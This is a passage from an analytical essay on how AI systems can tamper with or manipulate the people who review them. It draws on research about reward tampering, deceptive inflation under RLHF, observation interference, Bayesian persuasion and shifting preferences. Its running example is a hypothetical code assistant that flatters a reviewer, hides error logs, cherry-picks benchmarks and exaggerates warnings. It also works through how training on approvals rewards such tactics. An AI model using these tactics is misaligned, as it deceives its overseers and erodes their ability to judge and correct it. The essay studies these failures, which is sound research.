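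This objection is correct about the remedy. Engineers can often keep a sensor out of a robot's reach, but reviewers have to read what they review. Kumar and colleagues accept that tampering is easier to avoid when a task involves inanimate objects than when it requires talking to the supervisor. *Alignment of Language Agents* suggests having one person talk to the system and another evaluate it. This removes some of the pressure, since the evaluator has not been won over during a long conversation. But like Mara, she has to choose whether to read the assistant's explanation. It can influence her too, but without it she may not understand the patch.

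The objection is weaker as an argument that sensors and overseers differ in structure. A robot's actions also affect what its camera records, which is why Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering allows an intended range of variation. Similarly, a technician must prepare a slide before a microscope can show anything useful. Both the robot and the technician have to affect the instrument, or what reaches it, in some ways and not in others.

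Some incentives to influence an overseer are desirable. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions including uninformativity, an agent that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward has only one incentive to influence that feedback, which is to make it more informative. Such an agent might explain a trace to Mara so that her verdict reveals more about what she wants. They add that this incentive can go wrong, as when an agent forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. Explaining and interrogating follow the same path in the diagram.

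### An overseer who also acts

Mara's cognitive state affects much more than the number she reports. If the assistant has persuaded her that speed matters more than readability, as in (h), she may rewrite the team's style guide after the review and judge her colleagues' code differently.

Everitt and colleagues' results for agents that optimise their current reward function assume that the function is *private* to the agent, meaning that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption is reasonable when the function is a small program on a nearby computer, although they note that it can fail even then, since an agent might alter its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a more general diagram. They call part of the world *delicate* if it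 is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as might be true of a person's political beliefs. Their diagram has an arrow from the delicate part to the rest of the world, and they point out that work on reward tampering often omits this arrow.

With the arrow in place, there is another path through Mara:

output → Mara's cognitive state → what Mara does → the world → reward

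She might start giving the assistant easier patches or delete a test it often fails. This path would remain even if her employer stopped using her verdicts and rewarded the assistant for passing tests instead. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, in which a personal assistant persuades its user that the services it can easily automate are the ones that matter most, so the user's requests become easier to satisfy.

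The missing privacy also weakens the remedy that Kasirzadeh and Evans thought might carry over, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts. If angry users open the app more often, the recommender again has an incentive to make the user angry. Her anger does not change any single prediction, but it lets the recommender make more recommendations and so collect more predicted clicks.

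An instrument's reading can also trigger actions. A thermostat's temperature sensor controls the heating, so warming the sensor with a match leaves the house cold. An overseer's judgment has many more such effects, and nobody can list them all. The objection therefore shows that the sensor diagram has too few paths to represent a person. The overseer's diagram still includes the path it shares with the sensor's, and its additional paths give a system more reasons to influence her.

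### Noticing, resisting and discounting

Unlike a camera with a photograph held up to its lens, Mara may notice that the assistant is flattering her and discount the compliment, or trust the patch less because of it. People who judge for a living often expect attempts to influence them.

Resistance changes how much an assistant gains from influencing someone. Suppose flattery raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points when Mara doesn't notice it, and lowers it by twenty when she does. Flattery then raises approval on average as long as she notices it less than a third of the time. If she noticed every time, flattery would lower approval and training would discourage it. But watching for flattery doesn't protect her from selected benchmarks, and training on her approvals would favour whichever kind of influence she is worst at spotting.

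Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two properties. Something is *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it seldom harm it, and *manipulable* if deliberate actions easily do. A puzzle box is both, since it stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet but opens under the right pressure in the right places. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and are pulled in many directions by different influences. That is some reassurance about accidental influence, but not much about a system that has learned from thousands of verdicts what sways people's judgments.

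People may not be stable either. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. They modified the training so that the system no longer had an incentive to change users' preferences. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were random. The researchers had built this effect into the simulation, as with the polarisation rule, but the result still shows that a system can change people without any incentive to do so. Analysing incentives is therefore not enough to establish that overseers' judgments are safe.

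Another approach is to penalise any tampering that people notice. Kumar and colleagues caution that this depends on detecting every form of tampering, and that giving a simulator a reliable tampering detector would mean assuming that human supervisors can always detect tampering if they try hard enough. Real tampering may also weaken people's ability to detect it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that persuades users to distrust the sources most likely to criticise it.

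Overseers have one defence that is hard to show in a causal diagram. If Mara finds out that she saw only four of twelve speed tests, she can ask for the other eight, reconsider her earlier approvals and read the next report more sceptically. The same benchmarks then affect her verdict differently than they did last week. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change in this way are difficult to model with such diagrams. If an assistant works with Mara for months, her loss of trust might matter more than a single approval, and a diagram of one review would not show it.

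### What the arrows leave out

If Mara's cognitive state includes her beliefs, all nine of the assistant's influences pass through it. Even the hidden error log in (g) changes her verdict only by giving her a false picture of how the run went. A diagram of the assistant's training therefore admits an incentive for both the lesson in trace reading and the flattery. Which influences would gain the assistant approvals depends on numbers the diagram doesn't contain. Pointing out the failing test in (a) and raising the alarm in (i) would probably lose it an approval, so a system trained on approvals has an incentive to avoid both.

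Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation is just as broad. Suppose the assistant teaches Mara to read traces because reviewers who can read them later approve more of its good patches. The assistant would not have given the lesson if lessons had no effect on reviewers. If their definition covered reviewers' skills as well as users' preferences, the lesson would count as tampering.

A model can also corrupt training data without altering the overseer's judgment. Hahm and colleagues showed that a model can skew the data through the answers it offers, even when raters judge quality correctly.

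The arrows also don't show whether a change in Mara makes her verdicts more accurate, since they look the same after a good lesson as after a compliment. When she is judging whether the patch stops the double sales, one could find out whether her accuracy has improved by checking her verdicts against what the code does.

Mara's choice between fast and readable code needs a different causal diagram. Her cognitive state affects both her verdict and what she wants, which is what the verdict was supposed to measure. Two people could agree on the whole diagram and still disagree about whether an assistant that argued for speed has tampered with her.

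## Feedback about facts: does the influence make the overseer more accurate?

Whether the patch stops the double sales doesn't depend on what Mara thinks of it. For questions like this, an obvious test is whether an influence makes her feedback more accurate, in which case it is legitimate, or less accurate, in which case it is tampering. By this test the lesson in reading traces is legitimate and hiding the error log is tampering, and nobody has to decide what counts as a fair argument.

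Psychologists, computer scientists and statisticians have each defined "track better" precisely, but their definitions don't always agree.

### Discrimination and the approval threshold

When an overseer starts approving more faulty patches, she may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI systems.

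Suppose every patch leaves Mara with an overall impression of its quality. Sound patches leave better impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves whose peaks lie some distance apart. Her *discrimination* is that distance, measured in standard deviations and written d′. Her *approval threshold* is how good an impression a patch has to make before she approves it. The number c gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so that zero is neutral and a negative value is lenient. Both numbers come from how often she approves each kind of patch:

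d′ = z(share of sound patches approved) − z(share of faulty patches approved)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound patches approved) + z(share of faulty patches approved)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The figures in this table are invented for illustration:

| Mara | Sound patches approved | Faulty patches approved | d′ | c | Correct verdicts if 50% of patches are sound | Correct verdicts if 90% are sound |
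|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| After flattery | 95% | 50% | 1.65 | −0.82 | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| After the lesson | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Flattery has hardly changed her ability to tell sound patches from faulty ones, but she now approves half of the faulty ones. The lesson has made her better at telling them apart without changing her threshold for approval. If half the patches are sound, only flattery raises her overall approval rate, so training on her approvals would again favour flattery.

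The last column shows why counting correct verdicts is a poor test. When nine in ten patches are sound, a reviewer who approves almost everything is usually right, so by this count flattery appears to have helped Mara slightly more than the lesson did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model of people taking advice from an AI system. When the system is more accurate than the person, being generally willing to accept its advice makes the person more accurate.

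A changed threshold is therefore not an error in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold when someone is checking work for mistakes. Applied to Mara, she should reject a patch when what she sees is more likely to come from a faulty patch than from a sound one by at least this factor:

(share of sound patches / share of faulty patches) × (stakes on a sound patch / stakes on a faulty patch)

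The stakes are the value of the right verdict plus the harm of the wrong one. If nine patches in ten are sound and the stakes are the same for sound and faulty patches, the factor is nine, and she should approve unless the signs of trouble are strong. If the stakes are nine times as high for a faulty patch, the factor falls to one, which is the neutral threshold she started with.

Flattered Mara behaves as if the factor were about four. That happens to be nearly ideal if four patches in five are sound and the stakes are equal. But she learned nothing from the flattery about how many patches are faulty or what a mistake would cost, and it would have influenced her just as much if most of the patches had been broken. If the assistant had instead shown her records of how its earlier patches turned out, her threshold would have depended on those results.

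*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a change in threshold without a detectable change in discrimination in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, either by itself or with additional help. These recommendations were right 70% of the time. A further group explored the evidence with AI assistance but got no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or discrimination (d′), but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present (their threshold, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34). The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone.

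Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and advocate designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. The shift may not have done any harm, because people working alone had been reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. An influence can also make an overseer stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some AI overseers rejected more correct answers when a longer account of the checking was attached.

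The same ambiguity affects teaching, since a lesson that seems to improve someone's judgment may only have made her more suspicious. Psychologists have disagreed about whether this happens with "inoculation" against misinformation, which uses games and videos to teach people the tricks behind fake news. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two such games and found that players had become readier to call any item false, but no better at telling true news from fake. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no general rise in suspicion. The larger analysis is the better guide to whether such lessons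 work. Reanalysis was needed because the earlier studies had compared average ratings, which can improve when people merely become warier.

### Work that looks better than it is

Signal detection theory treats a verdict as a yes or a no, but raters in RLHF usually compare two pieces of work, so what matters is how good each one looks. Lang and colleagues measure the gap between how good a course of action looks to a rater, given what she can see, and how good it is. They call this gap the *overestimation error* when the course of action looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* when it looks worse. They average each error over the courses of action produced by a policy, which is a system's way of choosing actions.

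They then define two failures by comparing a trained policy with the best one available:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the trained policy by more, and it looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the trained policy by less, but its work is worse.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Instead, anxious to make a good impression, the student spends the whole hour on last week's work. The adviser gets a more accurate picture of that work, but the project suffers.

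Their main theorem concerns what RLHF learns from unlimited comparisons when the rater sees only part of what happened and the same events always look the same to her. If none of the truly best policies is among those that look best to her, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof uses the fact that how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The learned policy looks better than a truly best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must be lower, which is overjustification.

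In the paper's example, an assistant that can hide error messages installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. A hidden failure loses 6, because the rater dislikes concealment. Half of all attempts succeed. If the rater sees a log that shows only the driver, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing it or that it hid a failure.

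| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors scores better with the rater because of the failed attempts. A visible failure has a total of −4, which the rater sees correctly. A hidden failure has a total of −5, but the rater sees an even chance of −5 or 1, which averages −2.

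If the rater were suspicious enough to think a hidden failure more than 83% likely whenever the log showed no failure, hiding failures would no longer give an advantage. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for concealment. If the rater minds a hidden failure no more than a visible one, r is zero, and hiding gives an advantage unless the rater is certain that a failure was hidden.

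But a suspicious rater can also make the assistant behave worse. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so that the assistant should install the driver and stop, for a true value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means concealment values the resulting log at −4.4. The same rater correctly values an open attempt at CUDA, which will probably fail, at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make the open attempt. Judged by accuracy alone, this is an improvement, because the rater's estimate is now perfectly accurate, but the true value has fallen by 3.5 points.

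Developers might instead keep the rater as she is and correct for her limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen a bad policy. They gave the learning algorithm exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log, and it found the best policy in three of the four, though they say it was lucky in one of those. In the case shown in the table, the policy it chose still hid errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. An algorithm could assign a very high value to success with the messages suppressed and still predict all her choices correctly.

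Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about her beliefs do little damage, but only where her choices leave no such ambiguity.

The analysis works well for the hidden error log in (g), but it doesn't cover flattery, a confident tone or an argument. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater sees only the state of the system, so their assistant can change the log but can't talk to her. They also assume that her way of interpreting what she sees stays fixed.

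### More and less informative signals

An overseer can also misread good evidence, through no fault of whoever supplied it. Statisticians can compare evidence in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone reads it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker could achieve with the first anything achievable with the second. Equivalently, signal B is no more informative than signal A if someone who saw only A could produce B by discarding or scrambling parts of A, without knowing the facts. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the version economists use, in which every rational decision-maker, whatever she wants, expects to do at least as well with the more informative signal.

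Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that for questions with two possible answers, the comparison between two signals depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error, the same rates used in signal detection theory. Mara's verdicts are a signal to her employer. If he reversed one in eight of her verdicts at random after the lesson, he would get the approval rates she had before it, 80% and 20%. Her new verdicts are therefore more informative, and he can do anything with them that he could do with the old ones.

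No such scrambling turns either set of verdicts, flattered or original, into the other. Neither set is more informative, so which one an employer should prefer depends on his patches. With equal stakes, he does better with the flattered verdicts if more than two thirds of the patches are sound. Blackwell's comparison leaves most pairs of signals unranked.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to define a form of tampering. An assistant *interferes with observations* if it gives the human a less informative signal than she would have received from another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Hiding the error log is a clear case, because the faulty run would have gone the same way with the log on Mara's screen.

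In an assistance game, a person and an AI system want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. An assistant of this kind will sometimes reveal errors without being asked. In one example, a package installation succeeds half the time on a machine with logging turned off. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 point if the package is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it. The best assistant turns logging on, because she then runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average.

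One might expect that such an assistant would never withhold anything. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why it might:

- **It knows something that it can't say.** A user lists ten versions of CUDA and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list.
- **It wants to learn her preferences.** A user is choosing between two computers that differ only slightly. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type of machine, so that her choice will reveal which type she prefers and it can choose for her later.
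- **She makes mistakes.** A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. The assistant shows her the summary.

In the third example, a less informative signal makes the user more accurate. The better setting is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and the worse setting is worth nothing. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose by the same kind of formula as RLHF raters, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, the user picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point and almost always when it is worth 7, or about 87% of the time overall. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4 points, the average, and chooses correctly 98% of the time. The summary is less informative because anyone could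 have written it from the manual. A rule that an assistant must always supply the most informative signal would therefore make some overseers less accurate.

The other two reasons disappear if the parties can talk freely. An assistant that can say "these versions won't work" doesn't need to remove them. Emmons and colleagues add that real communication takes time and often fails, so the problem may persist in practice.

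Whether removing the incompatible versions is interference depends on what the user knows. A user who doesn't know why the list is short has lost information, but one who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with an ideal user, there is always a best solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. They also show that a user who knows the policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, so things she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time, even if the assistant is withholding something. Mara doesn't know what training has taught her assistant to leave out, so neither result helps her much.

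### The prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can get far more approvals than the facts justify, even when the overseer knows the persuader's policy, reasons perfectly and hears only the truth.

A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows what he chose, and he must report the result honestly. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a complete investigation, she would convict the guilty 30%.

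The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so in three sevenths of cases when the defendant is innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

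When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability one half. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions instead of 30, even though the judge knows he designed the investigation to get more convictions.

The judge's verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The investigation is more informative than none in Blackwell's sense, but she gains nothing from it. Deceptive inflation doesn't occur, because her average estimate of the chance of guilt is 30% with or without the evidence. The prosecutor only changes how her estimates are spread across cases, so that as many as possible just reach the level at which she convicts.

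The prosecutor, then, has done nothing wrong by any of these measures if we compare the result with having no evidence, but he has caused 30 wrongful convictions if we compare it with a complete investigation. We can't apply the criterion until we decide which comparison is right. For a code assistant that chooses which tests to run, the right comparison probably depends on whether running all of them would have been reasonable.

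A higher standard of proof reduces what the prosecutor can gain. His best investigation produces convictions at a rate equal to the prior probability of guilt divided by the probability the judge requires. If she requires 90% instead of 50%, he gets about 33 convictions per hundred, three more than if she knew the complete truth. Robertson, an economist, shows that the prosecutor still benefits somewhat even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he doesn't underestimate this aversion. Mara's threshold therefore protects her against selectively chosen evidence as well as faulty patches, and flattery that lowers it makes such evidence more effective.

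The model is artificial, since real overseers rarely know how their evidence came about. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a post on persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli also doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. But an overseer who knows less than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would generally be easier to persuade. The example shows that a verdict can be inaccurate even when the persuader is honest and the judge reasons perfectly.

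### Selected benchmarks and a false alarm

In (d), the assistant ran twelve speed tests and showed Mara the four in which its patch did well. Whether the patch is faster than the old code is also a question of fact. Unlike the judge, Mara may not know that the assistant left anything out.

Suppose the patch doesn't affect speed, so each test has an even chance of favouring it. If the assistant had run only four tests, the chance that all four favoured the patch would be 1 in 16, and Mara would be right to be impressed. With twelve tests to choose from, the chance of at least four good results is 93%. If the patch really is faster and wins each test 80% of the time, the chance is above 99.9%. Four good results chosen from twelve are therefore almost worthless as evidence, because a useless patch would nearly always produce them too.

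Over many patches, then, this practice makes Mara's verdicts on speed much less accurate than an honest report would, so the criterion gives the expected answer. For a single review, it may not. If this patch happens to be faster, the selected results have led her to a true belief that she might not otherwise have held. Honest influence can also mislead her. In (a), the assistant points to a failing test that she had overlooked, but if the test itself is broken, this may lead her to reject a sound patch. It therefore makes more sense to apply the criterion to an assistant's general practice than to a single remark.

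This repair leaves some doubt about (d). If Mara knows that the assistant always shows its four best results out of twelve, she can allow for that, and she is at least as well informed as if it had shown her nothing. Many people would still think that an assistant working for her ought to show her all twelve. They can appeal to accuracy only if they compare showing four results with showing all twelve, and they need a further reason to use that comparison rather than one with showing nothing.

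The exaggerated warning in (i) is a harder case, because it seems to pass even as a general practice. Suppose the assistant tells Mara that a mistake could erase every customer's records, and she then checks so carefully that she approves 75% of sound patches and only 5% of faulty ones. Her d′ rises from 1.68 to about 2.3, so the assistant's lie has made her better at detecting faults.

A defender of the criterion could reply that the lie damaged a different measurement. Mara's verdicts on faults have improved, but if her manager asked how much harm the patch could do, she would give a badly wrong answer. Her threshold for rejecting a patch also depends on how much harm she thinks a mistake would do, so the false belief makes her reject some sound patches she would otherwise have rightly approved. The improvement in her verdicts may not last either, because once she discovers that the warnings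 are exaggerated, she may ignore a true one.

These are good reasons to expect that lying will usually make overseers less accurate in the end, but they don't cover every case. If the assistant lies only occasionally, nobody else relies on Mara's estimate of the danger, and the faults she catches matter more than the sound patches she rejects, then accuracy counts in favour of the lie. Anyone who still thinks the lie is illegitimate must be relying on another standard, perhaps that Mara was entitled to the truth when deciding how to spend her afternoon.

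### Accuracy that adds nothing

A further problem arises if the assistant judges code better than Mara does. Suppose it classifies 95% of patches correctly and she classifies 80%. It could easily make her more accurate by persuading her to agree with it about everything. Emmons and colleagues found a version of this in a simulation where a person chose one of five products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounted to making the choice for her.

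An overseer who always agrees with the assistant can't catch its mistakes. Suppose the assistant mistakes 50 of 1,000 faulty patches for sound ones and submits them. Mara, judging for herself, recognizes 80% of faulty patches, so if her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, she catches 40 of the 50. If she defers to the assistant, she catches none of them, even though her accuracy over all 1,000 rises to 95%.

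Blackwell's comparison suggests a better requirement, which is that the assistant's opinion and the overseer's verdict together should be more informative than the opinion alone. Her employer already has the assistant's opinion, because the assistant only submits a patch it thinks is good enough. When she defers to the assistant, anyone could work out her verdict from its opinion, so the verdict adds no information. The requirement still allows the lesson in trace reading, which helps her find faults the assistant missed, but it counts against an assistant that merely gains her trust, even if the trust is deserved.

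All of these measures require knowing which patches were sound. Benk and Miller could calculate d′ because they used puzzles with known answers. Mara's employer can wait to see whether customers report double sales, or mix patches with known faults into her queue. But people mostly rely on an overseer's judgment when they have no easier check. If a program could tell whether a patch was sound, the developers could use it instead of Mara's judgment to reward the assistant.

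The check also has to be one the assistant can't influence. If the employer learns about failures from error logs that the assistant can hide, it will record some of Mara's mistaken approvals as correct. Asking a second reviewer doesn't help if the same cover note has misled him too.

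## Feedback about preferences: when influence changes what is being measured

Suppose Mara can choose between two patches that both stop the double sales. One is plain and a little slow, and the other is fast but hard to read. Before the assistant argues for either, she would give the plain patch seven out of ten and the fast one four. The assistant then argues, as in (h), that speed matters more than readability in checkout code. This persuades her, and she now gives the fast patch seven and the plain one four.

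If her scores are supposed to measure what she wants, they were accurate both before and after the argument, because her liking for the fast patch rose by the same three points as its score. Similarly, someone who heats a room to raise the reading on its thermometer leaves the thermometer accurate, even though nobody asked for a warmer room.

None of the accuracy tests can classify this influence as tampering. Discrimination and Blackwell's comparison of signals both require a question with a fixed answer, but an argument about what makes code good changes which patches count as good. The personal assistant described by Kumar and colleagues, which persuades its user to value the services it can easily automate, would therefore receive feedback that is perfectly accurate about the user's new values.

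### A model in which preferences can change

To describe such cases, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, each written θ, that the person might be in;
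- a set A of actions the AI system can take;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores any action and its result as the person would in that state.

The system's actions can therefore change θ as well as the world. Each version of the person also scores every action, including actions the system would take while she was in a different state. For example, Mara can have a view today about how the assistant should treat her after it has changed her mind.

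Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in θ along with preferences because existing methods of learning rewards from people can't separate the three. Such a method might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to say that eating breakfast or learning a new fact has changed someone's preferences. But to exclude such changes, developers would need a way to tell which part of a judgment comes from preference and which from appetite or belief.

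A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total reward according to R_θ. If one policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that whatever the system does, the person would have preferred something else in at least one of those states.

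Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The two versions of Bob give these scores per step:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
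| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Now suppose the system tries to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step. The first exposure subtracts 100 points, because Bob is still his natural self when it happens. Every later exposure adds 100.

| Steps the system plans for | Total if it always shows the theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
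| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob earns more reward than not influencing him when the planning horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count, exceeds two. Yet Bob in his natural state would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give the same score to ten steps of inaction.

If the numbers are right, Bob gains more than he loses from being influenced. That justifies influencing him only if the two Bobs score on the same scale, so that one's points can make up for the other's. Carroll and colleagues doubt that they do. If natural Bob knew how his scores would be used, he could protect himself by objecting more strongly, say at −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

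Adding up scores across versions of a person can even favor a choice that every version likes less. In another of the paper's examples, a person originally gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. Once influenced, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 185, because she gives both options higher scores once influenced.

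It also doesn't help to treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. Whoever writes that function still has to decide whether to score each step by the standards of Bob before the step, Bob after it, or some other version of Bob.

### The same numbers in a different story

Carroll and colleagues retell the example with a woman called Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When Diana is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged +100, even for times when she will be tired, and being left alone −100.

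Diana's numbers and transitions are all the same as Bob's. Many people who would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would be happy for Diana to get her nudge. But a rule based only on the states, scores and transitions has to treat the two alike, so it will get one of them wrong if the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

Carroll and colleagues rate the outcome in which the trainer nudges Diana as hard to assess, since she may have good reason to want some peace. They conclude only that the right answer may not be identifiable from the formal structure. One can also object that the model is incomplete. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is good for people, and Diana presumably chose to have a trainer. A fuller model that included these facts could tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model omits,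 but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people in the form of rewards. In any case, somebody would first have to decide that truth, health or consent distinguishes the cases, and that decision can't be derived from the scores.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

A designer training a system in such a setting must choose an objective, and every objective gives some version of the person authority over the others. Several objectives use an *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's cognitive state would have developed had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it makes her cognitive state develop differently from this baseline, and that an objective creates an incentive to influence her if all its optimal policies do so. This definition of an incentive includes side effects, unlike the definition of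 an instrumental goal in Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams.

They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changes that make her easier to please later | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Anything that makes her look back with approval | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist even with a horizon of one step |
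| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Changes that serve her first goals | Can lock in old preferences or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment under inaction | Changes that serve those preferences | Gives up on helping her improve beyond the baseline, and can still push her away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that her development matches the baseline | None | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
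| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Changes that pay at once | Rewards clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers consider correct | Changes that serve that version's goals | Designers have to pick the version, and serving its goals may mean changing her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Changes that no version considers worse than inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

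Current training methods resemble some of these. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly maximizes real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Mara likewise scores the fast patch after reading the argument for speed, so her earlier opinion isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions, for example that raters start every comparison in the same frame of mind. Without those assumptions, the learned reward is an arbitrary mixture of many people's judgments in many moods, and they see little reason to expect it to strike the right balance.

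Though it looks cautious, initial reward, which always scores the system by the person's original preferences, can still give the system a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10. Judged by his original preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he will wish the assistant would stop.

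The same objective can also prevent change. If developers learn Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. Collecting new feedback periodically might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for more of the same.

The last objective in the table starts from a condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that policy π is expected to produce, as scored by the person in cognitive state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

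EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

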